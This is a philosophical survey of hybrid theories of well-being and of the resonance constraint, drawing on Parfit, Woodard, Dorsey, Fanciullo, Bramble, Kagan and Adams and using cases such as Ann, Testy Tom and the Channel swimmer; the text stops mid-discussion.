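# Hybrid theories of well-being and the requirement that goods be endorsed

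## What well-being is, and what makes a theory of it hybrid

In philosophy, well-being is how well a person's life goes for her. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what it consists in. Some hold that it depends on the person's own attitudes, such as what she enjoys or wants. Others hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a person's life better whatever she thinks of them. Hybrid theories combine the two ideas. On the best-known versions, a life goes well when the person enjoys, wants or endorses things that really are worth having. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists two influential early discussions, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Much of the interest in hybrid theories comes from a disputed requirement that nothing can be good for a person unless it connects somehow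 with what she cares about.

### Good for someone, for its own sake

A theory of well-being is an account of which things are good or bad for a person in themselves. Access to clean water generally makes people better off, and a house fire makes them worse off, but Chris Heathwood (2020) explains in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that both do so only by causing something else. Clean water prevents disease, which brings pain and cuts short the things people want to do. Somewhere in that chain are things that are good or bad in themselves, and the theory would include those but not the water.

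Being good for someone also differs from being good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Moral goodness is also different, since wicked people can prosper and decent people can have miserable lives. If a swindler dies rich, loved and contented, one can deplore this and still think that his life went well for him.

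### Three families of theory

Most philosophers sort theories of well-being as Parfit (1984) did in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, the ten-page appendix that PhilPapers singles out.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. On this view, knowledge and friendship are good for people because, and to the extent that, people find them pleasant. The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing about the machine. Many people think a life in the machine would be worse than a real life that felt exactly the same, but a hedonist must say they are equally good.

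Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or know that she got it. This deals with the machine, because its user wanted to write a novel and has not written one. But the theory also counts desires that seem to have nothing to do with a person's well-being. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that everyone believes to be fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so he suggests counting only desires about one's own life. Even with that restriction, the standard worry remains that people can want the wrong things. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, a survey of the field, borrows a case from Richard Kraut. A man has the project of knocking down as many icicles as he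 can before they melt, and he hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to reach the ones on tall buildings. Woodard adds the supposition that he takes no pleasure in it. Kraut thinks that the man gains nothing by getting what he wants.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* lists five: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. It leaves out the appreciation of beauty, which is on many other lists. Hooker tests each candidate by imagining two lives as alike as possible except that one has more of it, then asking which life is better for the person living it and whether anything other than the candidate could explain the difference. The standard worry about objective-list theories, which philosophers call alienation, is that they count things as good for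 people who get nothing out of them. Heathwood's *Welfare* (2010) describes a carpenter who is happy in his trade, plays softball after work and finds the highest forms of intellectual activity hollow. It seems doubtful that his life would be better for him if he went through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake, and the people who love him would hardly urge him to do it.

### Round in a circle

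The worries about desires and about lists push in opposite directions. Someone who agrees with Kraut about the icicles may first try to repair the desire theory by counting only the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts and thought clearly. This rules out some mistakes, such as wanting to drink from a glass that in fact holds acid, but it does not obviously rule out the icicles, because the man is not wrong about any fact. It can also count the wrong desires. Heathwood points out that he might prefer caviar and experimental music if he were perfectly informed, but getting them would do him no good if he actually hates them. There is also a suspicion that whoever decides which desires count as properly informed is relying on an unstated list of things worth wanting, in which case it would be more honest to adopt the list. But a list theory still faces the carpenter example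 and the thought that a person's good has to connect with what he cares about, which made the desire theory attractive.

A desire theorist can avoid this circle by saying that the icicle project, odd as it is, really does benefit the man who has it, and some of the cases against desire theories are weaker than they look. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but produces, every morning, an extremely strong desire for another injection, which the user can always have at once. If well-being were the sum of fulfilled desires, addicting someone to this drug would benefit her. Parfit finds this absurd and proposes to count only a person's "global" desires, those about her life as a whole or some large part of it, including her wish not to be an addict. Heathwood, who has defended a desire theory, replies that Parfit cannot describe the case consistently, because Parfit also thinks that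 a pleasure is just an experience one wants while having it. On that account the injection is pleasant, and wanting it every morning seems more like being fond of morning coffee than like an addiction.

Still, many people find both worries compelling, and so have an obvious reason to look for a theory that keeps something from each side.

### Parfit's suggestion

Parfit's appendix ends with a sketch of such a theory. He starts from an argument that, he says, has made some people hedonists. A person could have knowledge, engage in rational activity and be aware of true beauty, yet enjoy none of it and have no desire for it to continue. These hedonists think it would then not be good for her, and they conclude that the value must lie in the enjoyment.

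The conclusion follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Write V(K) for the value of knowledge alone, V(E) for the value of enjoyment alone, and V(K and E) for the value of the two together. The hedonists find that V(K) = 0 and infer that V(E) = V(K and E). They need a further premise for that:

V(K and E) = V(K) + V(E)

Parfit thinks it more plausible that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that knowledge a person doesn't enjoy is worth 0, enjoyment of nothing in particular is worth 0, and enjoying one's knowledge is worth 10. If we remove the enjoyment, all 10 units are lost, so by the hedonists' method the enjoyment was worth 10. But if we remove the knowledge instead, all 10 units are also lost, so by the same method the knowledge was worth 10 too, and the parts add up to twice the whole. Removing a part shows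 how much value the whole loses without it, which can differ from what the part is worth by itself.

The idea that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts taken separately is older than Parfit. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, traces it to G. E. Moore, who in 1903 called it the principle of organic unities. Parfit uses it to suggest that what is good for someone may be to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. He writes that hedonists and list theorists each "saw only half of the truth", because each mistook something necessary for something sufficient.

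He says only that one might claim the view combines what is most plausible in its rivals, without endorsing it himself. He first says that either half without the other would have "little or no value", and a few lines later makes the much stronger claim that it would have none. He also treats pleasure and wanting as the same thing. His view that pleasures are wanted experiences partly justifies this, but anyone who separates the two has to decide which of them the theory requires.

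Hurka adds a correction, arguing that hedonists did not really see half of the truth. Someone who reads a poem without enjoying it, while enjoying a piece of chocolate, has an objective good and a pleasure at the same time, but this isn't the combination Parfit had in mind. The pleasure has to be pleasure *in the poem*. Hedonists valued pleasure simply as pleasure, and the chocolate supplies that just as well.

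### Constituents and factors

Objective-list theorists usually put pleasure on their lists, as Hooker does, but this doesn't make their theories hybrid. Woodard's distinction between constituents and factors explains the difference. A constituent is something that well-being consists in, and a factor is a condition that explains why something counts as a constituent. Suppose a biologist understands how a cell works and enjoys understanding it. Hooker would count two goods in her life, the knowledge and the pleasure, each of which would still benefit her without the other. He is a pluralist, meaning that he thinks well-being has several constituents. A typical hybrid theorist would count one good, her enjoying what she understands, and would explain why it is good for her by two factors, that how a cell works is worth understanding and that she enjoys understanding it. A hybrid theory can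 therefore have a single constituent.

On the strongest hybrid theories, nothing benefits a person unless both conditions hold. Woodard calls this claim joint necessity, and he thinks a theory can be hybrid without it, as long as the contribution of one factor depends on the other. That contribution need not fall to zero when the other factor is missing. Let *e* stand for how much a person enjoys something and *g* for how good the thing is. The formulas below are far too simple for anyone to hold, but they show how the structures differ.

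| | Pluralist: *e* + *g* | Joint necessity: *e* × *g* | Weaker hybrid: *e* + *g* + (*e* × *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys something worthless (*e* = 3, *g* = 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| She has something worthwhile and feels nothing (*e* = 0, *g* = 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| She enjoys something worthwhile (*e* = 3, *g* = 3) | 6 | 9 | 15 |

For the pluralist, an extra unit of enjoyment always adds 1 to well-being. Under joint necessity it adds *g*, and in the weaker hybrid it adds 1 + *g*, so in both hybrids the same enjoyment benefits a person more when its object is better.

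Hurka gives the usual reason for not simply adding goods up. If we did, a life of nothing but mindless pleasures, such as eating chocolate or rolling in the mud, could be ideal provided the pleasures were intense enough. Some hybrids have the same problem. If *e* = 1,000 and *g* = 0 in the table, the weaker hybrid also ranks the life of mindless pleasure above the enjoyable and worthwhile life in the bottom row. Only joint necessity rules this out completely, unless a theory limits how much worthless pleasure can contribute. Pluralists can let the relative value of a good rise as a life has less of it, so that for someone rich in pleasure a little knowledge adds more than a lot of further pleasure. The contribution of one good then depends on another, so by Woodard's test such a theory looks at least half hybrid. The remaining difference is that the pleasure can come from chocolate and need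 have nothing to do with the knowledge.

Hurka doubts that hybrid theories are as distinctive as their defenders think. Pleasure counts only when it fits its object, and whether it fits does not depend on any further attitude the person has. If we take the part to be this fitting pleasure rather than pleasure in general, it may have value of its own, and the value of the whole may be the sum of the values of its parts.

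How a hybrid theorist weighs the two factors makes a practical difference. Heathwood imagines wanting to thank a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy a Miles Davis concert. If Davis's music deserves enjoyment much more, a hybrid theorist may have to say that the Davis ticket is the greater benefit, which is not how anyone thinks about thanking a friend. Woodard replies that this holds only for some hybrids, and that a theorist who gives enough weight to the friend's enjoyment will choose the Madonna ticket. Anyone who sets out to help other people, including the designers of a machine meant to help them, faces a version of this choice between providing what people ask for and providing what the helper takes to be good for them. Hybrid theories seem to offer a third option, looking for things that are worth having and that the person will also be glad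 to have.

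## A person left cold by her job, family and religion: the resonance constraint

Ann finds her job tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative and toxic, and her religion only shames and demeans her. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, uses her case to ask what goes wrong when someone insists that these things are still good for her. Suppose an aunt insists on this because she believes that work, family and faith in themselves make anyone's life better, including Ann's, apart from practical benefits such as paying the rent. Most people would think the aunt has missed something, but it is hard to say what.

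Part of the trouble is that Ann's family is a bad one. Someone who thinks loving relationships are good for people can agree with Ann about her relatives, since they don't give her that good. Ann's religion also hurts her, which is worse than leaving her cold. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, describes two proposals about what follows if you hate cats. One is that not having a cat is good for you, and the other, which philosophers have advanced more recently, is that having a cat is bad for you. By the second proposal's reasoning, Ann's religion is bad for her, and the aunt's mistake is easy to spot.

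To test whether indifference alone stops something from being good for a person, suppose that Ann's work helps people find housing, her relatives are kind and fond of her, and her church treats her decently, but she feels nothing for any of it and sees no value in it. Heathwood's carpenter, who would get nothing out of studying chemistry for its own sake, is in much the same position. The aunt's claim is now harder to dismiss, but many philosophers would still reject it. They rely on the resonance constraint, the principle that nothing is good for a person unless it connects in some way with her favouring attitudes, meaning what she likes, enjoys, wants, values or endorses.

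### Three statements of the idea

In a widely quoted passage of *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton doubts that every normative judgment has to resonate with the person it applies to. (A rule against theft presumably applies to a thief who finds nothing attractive in it.) But he thinks that what is good for someone must have some connection to what that person would find at least a little "compelling or attractive" if he were thinking rationally and knew the facts. He calls the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

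Connie Rosati wrote ten years later that a person's good must be "made for" or "suited to" her. This suggests that the good must fit her, and Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, thinks that fit is a different idea from Railton's. He separates four claims about resonance that philosophers tend to run together: that a good must fit the person, that she must not be alienated from it, that it must not leave her emotionally cold, and that she has the authority to decide what is good for her. Someone could accept one of these and reject another. For example, a good might fit a person and still leave her cold, as a coat can fit someone who takes no pleasure in wearing it.

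Dale Dorsey's version, from 2017, is more exact. Something is good for a person only if she takes a valuing attitude, of the right sort, towards it. Write G(x, p) for "x is good for p in itself" and V(p, x) for "p takes the right sort of valuing attitude towards x". Then:

G(x, p) → V(p, x)

On Dorsey's version of the resonance constraint, something is good for a person only if she values it. Subjectivists about well-being, who hold that things are good for a person because she values, wants or likes them, also accept the converse, that something is good for her if she values it. The strictest hybrid theorists hold that a subjective and an objective condition are both necessary. Those whose subjective condition is valuing accept Dorsey's constraint but reject the converse, because they also require that the thing be worth valuing. Subjectivists and the strictest hybrid theorists therefore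 share the constraint, and part of the case for hybrid theories depends on whether it is true.

The phrase "of the right sort" leaves several choices open, and the aunt's prospects depend on how one makes them.

### Ann as she is, and Ann with all the facts

Under Railton's proviso, the question is what Ann would care about if she were rational and aware, rather than what she cares about now. In his own theory, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Ann may not know that three families have homes because of reports she filed. If knowing this would make her want to want her job, the job may already be good for her, even though it bores her.

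We have good reason to idealise in this way. If only Ann's present attitudes counted, then during a severe depression in which nothing appealed to her, nothing would be good for her in itself, not even a visit from her oldest friend. The visit could still be good for her as a step towards recovery, but its value to her seems to go beyond that.

On the other hand, the more Ann has to change before the job appeals to her, the less its appeal seems to have to do with her. Heathwood describes a man who hates caviar but would prefer it if he were perfectly informed. The thought of his better-informed self is no comfort to him. Alwood makes this complaint about Railton's theory, on which something can be good for a person who feels nothing for it, as long as his idealised self wants him to have it. Railton expects the views we would hold without our present mistakes to have some appeal to us as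 we are now, but this is a psychological claim that may be false of Ann.

The first test is whether Ann would care about her job under the improved conditions. Rosati's solution adds a second, which is roughly that Ann, in her ordinary state of mind, must also care about what she would want under those conditions. If Ann trusts the judgment she would make if she were calmer and better informed, that judgment can bear on what is good for her even before she shares it.

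### Valuing, wanting and feeling

A hybrid theory must also specify which attitudes count. Valuing seems a natural candidate, but it's not obvious what valuing is. *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism* (Kelley 2021) presents Dorsey as holding that a person values something if she would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is good for her. Kelley objects by pointing to welfare nihilists, who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. A nihilist can still break a leg or fall in love, and it is hard to accept that neither makes any difference to how well her life goes. Babies and cats presumably value nothing either, yet things can be good for them.

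Wanting is a less demanding requirement, and it seems too weak. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good about the radio's being on. If wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, he wants the radios on, but he seems to gain nothing when he succeeds. Fanciullo observes that Ann is in the same position every time she attends a pointless meeting. She goes on purpose, so she has some motive for going, and if the constraint required only a motive, the aunt could cite her attendance as a sign that the job engages her.

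He concludes that the relevant attitudes are those that involve some positive feeling, such as longing for a cigarette, wanting to see one's partner after a long absence, or liking pizza. He calls this affective engagement. It can be slight, and it covers desires, pleasures, emotions and moods. If we imagine that Quinn's man is thrilled at the prospect of turning on another radio, it does seem that doing so might benefit him.

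Requiring a good to come with feeling has an awkward consequence for people who value something but feel nothing for it. A monk may think prayer the best thing in his life and keep praying through years in which it is dry and joyless. Under this requirement, prayer is not good for him in itself during those years, and telling him so would be rather alienating. Fanciullo could answer that nobody can regard prayer as precious without at least a trace of feeling for it. Whether that is true is partly a question about how minds work, so we can't settle it with intuitions about well-being alone.

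### Each instance, or the kind of thing

The Knowledge Lover case, from a recent defence of hedonism, raises the question of how closely a person's attitudes must match a good for it to benefit them. David has arranged his life around learning. He leaves encyclopedias about the house, does an hour of research every night, and is nearly always glad to have learned something. One day, when he has the flu, he reads an entry and doesn't care at all about what he learns. Joe has never cared about learning anything. If a person must favour each particular instance of a good, we have no more reason to think the new knowledge is good for David than we would if Joe had learned it. But the knowledge does seem to connect with David's attitudes, because he cares about knowledge in general.

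Philosophers use "token" for a particular instance and "type" for the kind of thing it is an instance of. A token version of the constraint requires Ann to favour her own family, while a type version allows her to favour families in general instead. The type version handles David well, but it can also support the aunt's argument. Suppose Ann has always cared about family life, but her own relatives, kind as they are, leave her cold. The aunt can say that Ann's family is an instance of something she favours. Ann can answer that she cares about closeness to one's family, which she lacks. Who is right depends on how we describe the type, and many instances can be described both as a type the person favours and as one she doesn't. The type version seems most plausible when, as with the flu, something temporary explains why a person who normally cares doesn't care today.

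A similar question is when a person must be attracted to a good. Someone may dread the idea of having children and then, once she has them, find that nothing matters more to her. Willem van der Deijl, whose argument Alwood discusses, distinguishes a narrow constraint, on which a person need only be attracted to a thing when it benefits her, from a broad one, on which she must also be attracted to it while deciding what to do. Desire theories meet only the narrow constraint, since people come to want things that they can't now imagine wanting. But the narrow constraint permits much alienation beforehand, so van der Deijl concludes that a wish to avoid alienation can't support it. The narrow constraint suits the aunt best, because it is met whenever "you'll thank me one day" turns out to be true.

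### Engagement without valuing

Dorsey's view gives a strange result for a person who spends her life eating, dancing, reading and playing, and who enjoys all of it but values none of it. If nothing is good for a person unless she values it, her life contains no more well-being than a life of staring at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo finds it much more plausible that her enjoyment makes her at least somewhat better off. He says that readers who don't care about enjoyment can make the same comparison with fulfilled desires or friendship.

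Fanciullo's own version, the engagement constraint, is that a thing is good for a person only if her having it involves her being affectively engaged. Unlike Dorsey's version, it requires positive feeling rather than valuing, and the feeling doesn't have to be about the good itself. Enjoyment meets the constraint because enjoying something is a way of being engaged by it, and it would be odd to demand that the person also enjoy her enjoyment. Friendship can meet it even for someone who doesn't value friendship, since he may still have had years of joy and affection with his friends. Fanciullo sees nothing intolerable in telling him that these friendships were good for him. Ann has no such feelings in connection with her job, family or religion, so on this version the aunt is still wrong about her.

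"Involves" is a loose word, though. Suppose that Ann loves singing in the church choir and feels nothing for the rest of her religion. Her religious life then involves some positive feeling, so the constraint no longer rules out the aunt's view. The aunt may still be wrong, because the constraint states only a necessary condition, but her view has met that condition rather easily. It would be more natural to say that the singing is good for Ann.

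Fanciullo seems to have a tighter link in mind when he applies the constraint to lists of objective goods. Friendship, play and happiness meet it because nobody can have them without feeling something. Knowledge fails because a person can know some inane fact that does nothing for her or even drives her mad, and religion fails because it can leave people like Ann cold. On this reading the choir makes no difference, since a person can have a religion without enjoying any part of it.

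On this reading, the constraint removes knowledge from the list but not enjoyed knowledge, which by definition engages the person who has it. A list theorist who wants to keep knowledge can therefore list enjoyed knowledge instead. Her view is then very close to a hybrid theory, and Alwood names Parfit's suggestion as one of the views that can accept a constraint against leaving people cold.

### Goods with feelings built in

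Guy Fletcher had proposed a list of this kind in 2013: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He argues that each involves the person's endorsement, desires or affection. A list theory can then respect Railton's point without saying that these things are good for a person *because* she wants them. Fletcher's list also implies that Ann's relatives are not her friends if she feels nothing for them. Some list theorists don't think goods have to involve such attitudes. The aunt could cite John Finnis, whom Alwood quotes. He held that taking part in basic goods, including knowledge, is good for a person even when it is "emotionally dry" and unsatisfying.

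Fletcher's list leaves out knowledge, which Hooker's includes, and this is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks that understanding the world benefits people. It is also unclear whether virtue always engages people. Someone may keep a difficult promise out of duty and feel only relief afterward. Alwood appeals to Aristotle's view that a virtuous person takes pleasure in doing the right thing, and he suggests adding that nobody can explain why friendship and virtue are good for people without mentioning pleasure or other good feelings. That addition makes the list look less varied, because every item on it is then good for people at least partly because of how it feels.

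### John, who denies that he benefits

Alwood argues that no theory can guarantee that people will not be alienated from their good. He imagines John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John gets some mundane thing that he wanted. He agrees that he wanted it and got it, but insists that it did not benefit him at all. A desire theorist has to say that John is mistaken. If he makes this mistake every time, he is systematically out of touch with what makes his life go well, which Alwood counts as a form of alienation. The same problem arises for any theory, because a person can always hold dogmatically to a rival one. Even if people could make things good for themselves by deciding that they are good, they could forget what they had decided.

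This seems right about people's judgments, but Railton was worried about something else. John wanted the thing, so it did engage him. His mistake is about whether getting it made his life better. Alwood adds that John's emotions might also fail to match what is good for him. A desire theorist who thinks that desires need no feeling would then face a harder case, because she would have to say that John benefits while feeling nothing.

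A weaker constraint would require only that a person not be *completely* alienated from her good. Alwood finds this constraint plausible, and John plausibly meets it. But Alwood points out that hedonists can accept it too, since someone who feels pleasure isn't completely alienated from it, even if she is trying to avoid it. So if subjectivists loosen the constraint enough to meet it themselves, some of their opponents will meet it as well.

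### Can resonance support subjectivism?

That is a problem for subjectivists because many of them rely on resonance as their main argument. People can want things as trivial as knocking down icicles, which casts doubt on the view that attitudes determine what is good for them. Subjectivists usually answer that the alternative would alienate people from their own good. Königs, in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022), calls his reply the No-Beating-Heart Challenge, after a description of resonance as the "beating heart" of subjectivism. He argues that no statement of the idea can support subjectivism, because none can meet three criteria: Distinctness, Exclusiveness and Explicitness. Distinctness matters because a statement that repeats subjectivism in other words gives nobody a new reason to believe it. Exclusiveness matters because a statement that objective theories can also meet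 gives no reason to prefer subjectivism. Explicitness matters because nobody can check whether a theory provides goods that "fit" a person until "fit" is given a literal meaning.

Other philosophers' versions seem to support him. Dorsey's arrow is one half of subjectivism, and someone who thinks that knowledge is good for people whether or not they value it has no reason to accept it. Alwood says something similar about the claim that each person has authority over her own good. Fanciullo's constraint is further from subjectivism, but hedonists and Fletcher can both accept it. Rosati's idea of fit is a metaphor until she explains it in terms of what a person would care about, which brings it much closer to the subjectivist's claim.

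Dorsey's constraint could still be true, and someone might believe it because it gives the right answer about Ann. But then their evidence is the example, which equally supports any other theory that gets Ann right, including hybrid theories. The looser constraints are more useful in an argument, even for subjectivists, because defenders of a theory that fails one of them can't dismiss the failure as a disagreement about whether subjectivism is true.

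### Pleasures that nobody asked for

Whether hedonism meets the resonance constraint depends on what pleasure is. On attitude theories, an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it or wants it to be happening. Nobody can then have a pleasure she doesn't favour, so hedonism easily meets the constraint. On felt-quality theories, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels, not because of her attitude to it. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, prefers a felt-quality theory and thinks hedonists shouldn't try to meet the constraint, because it is false.

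Bramble's first counterexample is Testy Tom, a grumpy old man in 1964 who despises the Beatles. An injury keeps him at home, where his wife plays their records several times a week. He finds himself tapping his toes and humming along to "Please Please Me", and is horrified to be enjoying it. Bramble thinks the pleasure makes Tom's life better in one respect, even if the stress makes it worse on balance. His other example is Disgruntled Dick, a retired colonel who considers love weak and worthless. When his long-lost daughter gets in touch, Dick feels glimmers of closeness for the first time in his life and sincerely wishes he didn't. Bramble suggests these feelings could be the best things that ever happen to him.

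I find it hard to imagine a reader who pities Dick for having felt them.

Both cases are persuasive, but only against some versions of the constraint. Tom neither values his pleasure nor wants it, so he is a counterexample to Dorsey's arrow, at least if a person's actual attitudes are what count. But Tom is humming along, which means he is engaged in Fanciullo's sense. Dick is engaged in that sense too, so neither man is left cold by his supposed good.

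Bramble also tries to explain why the constraint attracts people. Choosing peppermint ice cream is pointless if you dislike peppermint, so it can seem that liking a thing is what makes it good for you. He thinks "liking" here just means that the flavour gives you pleasure, as a hedonist would expect. He also suspects that some philosophers confuse a claim about what is good for a person with a claim about what others may impose on her. Tom's wife, for example, may have been wrong to play him the records even though he benefited from them.

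Van der Deijl thinks that felt-quality hedonists can meet the narrow constraint. A pleasant feeling is one that feels good, and he argues that a feeling can't feel good to someone unless it attracts her at least somewhat while it lasts. An ascetic who disapproves of pleasure would then be like a dieter who turns down a cake that she still finds tempting. The step from feeling good to attracting is doubtful. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, report feeling pain without minding it. If they are right, perhaps people can also feel pleasure without liking it. Hedonists could reply that a feeling isn't pleasant if the person is wholly indifferent to it, but that reply brings them close to an attitude theory.

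Bramble is a hedonist mainly because he accepts the experience requirement, a stricter principle on which nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting what her experiences are like. He argues that if fame could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could do so after she had died, but Van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame doesn't seem to make his life any less unfortunate. Alwood believes that an experience requirement is the best way to make sense of talk about leaving people cold. On his version, something is good for a person only if she has positive feelings about it.

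Both requirements conflict with a natural hybrid view. Suppose that what is good for a singer is to be famous and to enjoy it, and that she loses her fame without finding out. Her experiences, including her pleasure, are just as they would have been. A hybrid theorist will say that she is worse off, and Bramble points out that this breaks his requirement, because it allows harm without any change in experience. It breaks Alwood's too, since he adds that a person's well-being can't worsen unless the quality of her experience does. But a hybrid theorist can consistently accept the part about benefits, that nothing is good for a person unless she has positive feelings about it, and reject the part about losses, so that a person can be worse off for losing a good without noticing.

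### What the aunt may say

On any of these views, the aunt may tell Ann that her job is useful, or that she might come to like it. They restrict only the claim that it is good for her in itself. Ann feels nothing for the job and sees no value in it. If she would still see none with all the facts, the aunt would be wrong to make that claim on every version of the constraint. The versions have different implications for women who differ slightly from Ann. Each cell of the table shows whether the aunt could be right to tell such a woman that her job is good for her in itself. "Possibly" means only that the constraint doesn't rule it out.

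| | Cold now, but would want the job if she had all the facts | Enjoys the job but doesn't value it | Values the job but feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She must value it as she is now | No | No | Possibly |
| She must be such that she would want it for herself with all the facts | Possibly | Depends on what she would then want | Depends on what she would then want |
| Having it must involve positive feeling | No | Possibly | No |
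| No constraint | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

The versions also call for different evidence. To use Railton's, the aunt has to know what her niece would want if fully informed, which she could easily confuse with what she wants for her niece. To use Fanciullo's, she can watch for signs that the job ever interests or amuses her niece. An outsider sometimes sees these signs better than the person herself. Bramble cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose wife can tell from his face that he is angry about doing the dishes even when he has looked for the anger and can't find it. People can presumably miss their own enjoyment too, so a woman who says her work does nothing for her may occasionally be wrong.

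## A swimmer who savours the Channel crossing: well-being as enjoying what is good

Robert Adams, a philosopher of religion and ethics, describes someone very unlike Ann in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). Woodard quotes the example. A woman has swum the English Channel, but she was tired, anxious and cold, and most of her hours in the water were unpleasant. Adams thinks we may still count the crossing as something she enjoys in her life, "if she savors the achievement". If she does, the crossing seems to benefit her partly because it was a fine thing to do and partly because she takes pleasure in having done it.

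Adams (2002) generalises this into a theory in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, which describes well-being as a life marked by "enjoyment of the excellent", where excellence is the goodness of whatever deserves love or admiration. The examples in the abstract of his chapter *Well-being and excellence* range from sunsets and mathematical proofs to unselfish deeds and the quality of an athletic performance, so a Channel swim can qualify. Adams is a theist and holds that excellent things are excellent because they resemble God. Someone could accept his view of well-being without the theology, but she would need another explanation of why swimming the Channel is excellent and knocking down icicles isn't. Both take planning and persistence. Perhaps the difference is that the swim requires rare strength and endurance, while knocking down the icicles mostly requires money for trucks. Woodard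 observes that most philosophers who propose theories like this have said more about the person's attitude than about what makes its object good.

### The joint necessity claim

Woodard gives a formula for what these theories have in common. Write C(x, p) for "x is a constituent of p's well-being", E(p, x) for "p subjectively engages with x" and O(x) for "x is objectively good". Then:

C(x, p) ↔ E(p, x) and O(x)

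The formula sets two conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. The crossing benefits the swimmer only if she engages with it, which is the resonance constraint with "engages with" in place of Dorsey's "values". It must also be objectively good, which is why the icicle man gains nothing. Because these two conditions are enough, the crossing doesn't have to be useful to anyone or form part of a larger plan.

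Woodard adds that the formula's right-hand side must *explain* the left. Suppose that only pleasure is good for people, and that people happen never to enjoy anything worthless. The formula would then be true if we let x stand for the things people enjoy, but hedonists would have the right explanation and hybrid theorists would not.

E stands for an attitude, which different philosophers take to be enjoying, wanting, loving or appreciating. The swimmer is a good test case because she had different attitudes at different times. Suppose she wanted to make the crossing for years, disliked most of it during the swim, and has enjoyed it ever since.

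### What kind of enjoyment counts

Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, proposes that a person is well off exactly when her life contains objective goods and she enjoys having them. He reaches this view by the familiar route from desire theories to objective-list theories and back. He rejects pleasure alone because people can take pleasure in worthless things, and objective goods alone because people can have them and get nothing out of them.

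Kagan has an unusual view of objective goods that a person doesn't enjoy because, as Hurka explains, he distinguishes how well off she is from how good her life is. If the swimmer had never enjoyed the crossing, it might still have made her life better, but it would not have made her better off. Pleasure in something worthless makes her at most a little better off.

Suppose the swimmer feels wonderful when she reaches the French beach. For this to be the kind of feeling Kagan has in mind, it has to be pleasure in the crossing, as with the poem and the chocolate, rather than in the hot soup that someone hands her. She must also enjoy the crossing for its own sake. If she is pleased only because a newspaper has promised her money for it, she is enjoying the prospect of money.

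The crossing must also be responsible for her pleasure. Suppose she feels nothing until a doctor gives her a drug that would make anyone delight in whatever they were thinking about, and she is thinking about her swim. She has an objective good and a pleasure directed at it, but the pleasure has little to do with whether the swim was good. It also isn't quite enough for the swim to cause the pleasure. The cold might give her a fever that has the same effect as the drug, so that the crossing causes the pleasure only by making her ill. Woodard reports that Kagan and Adams both recognise the problem of specifying the right kind of causal connection. A natural suggestion is that she must be responding to the features that make the crossing good, such as its difficulty and how well she swam.

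It is less clear whether she must also believe that the crossing is good. An AI-generated abstract of Kagan's article, which is only a rough guide to it, attributes this requirement to him. The requirement seems too strict, because it would exclude a modest swimmer who thinks that swimming the Channel is a silly stunt but enjoys remembering how steady her stroke was in the eleventh hour. Hurka requires only that a person enjoy a thing either for its goodness or for the properties that make it good, and the modest swimmer does the latter. A belief requirement would also exclude young children's enjoyment of being loved, since they presumably have no view about its value.

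### Virtue

If being well off means enjoying good things, then a well-off person must be the sort of person who enjoys them. Kagan calls pleasure in an objective good "a form of virtue", because virtue consists partly in loving what is good. According to the abstract, he concludes that being well off requires at least some virtue.

On Kagan's view, the contented swindler from the beginning of this report can be well off without being honest, provided he enjoys some real goods, such as the company of his friends. He would fail to be well off only if all his pleasures were in things like money and the humiliation of his rivals.

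Hurka argues that if pleasure in the crossing adds value because it is a fitting response to something good, other fitting responses should add value too. Suppose the swimmer had given up two miles from France and been miserable about it. Her misery would have been a fitting response to a real failure, and Hurka thinks that such a pairing can have some value of its own, even if the badness of the failure and the pain outweighs it. He also asks why wanting should count for less than enjoying. Kagan holds that someone who reads poetry and wants to be reading it doesn't, just for that, get the special benefit that comes from enjoying it, but her desire fits the poetry as well as enjoyment would.

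Kagan's restriction to pleasure has some merit, since it would be strange to call someone well off because she was miserable about the right things. Hurka answers that pleasure is good in its own right, so we can count it separately without making it a condition for the other benefit. His objection to the exclusion of desire is harder to answer, and it matters for the swimmer, who spent most of the crossing wanting to do something she didn't enjoy.

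### When does she benefit?

Adams's example makes it difficult to insist that the good and the enjoyment must happen at the same time. But Woodard notes that we may be uneasy about saying someone enjoyed a good if years or decades separate the two. Suppose the woman swims the Channel at 25, hates to think about it, and then at 60 finds her old logbook and is thrilled.

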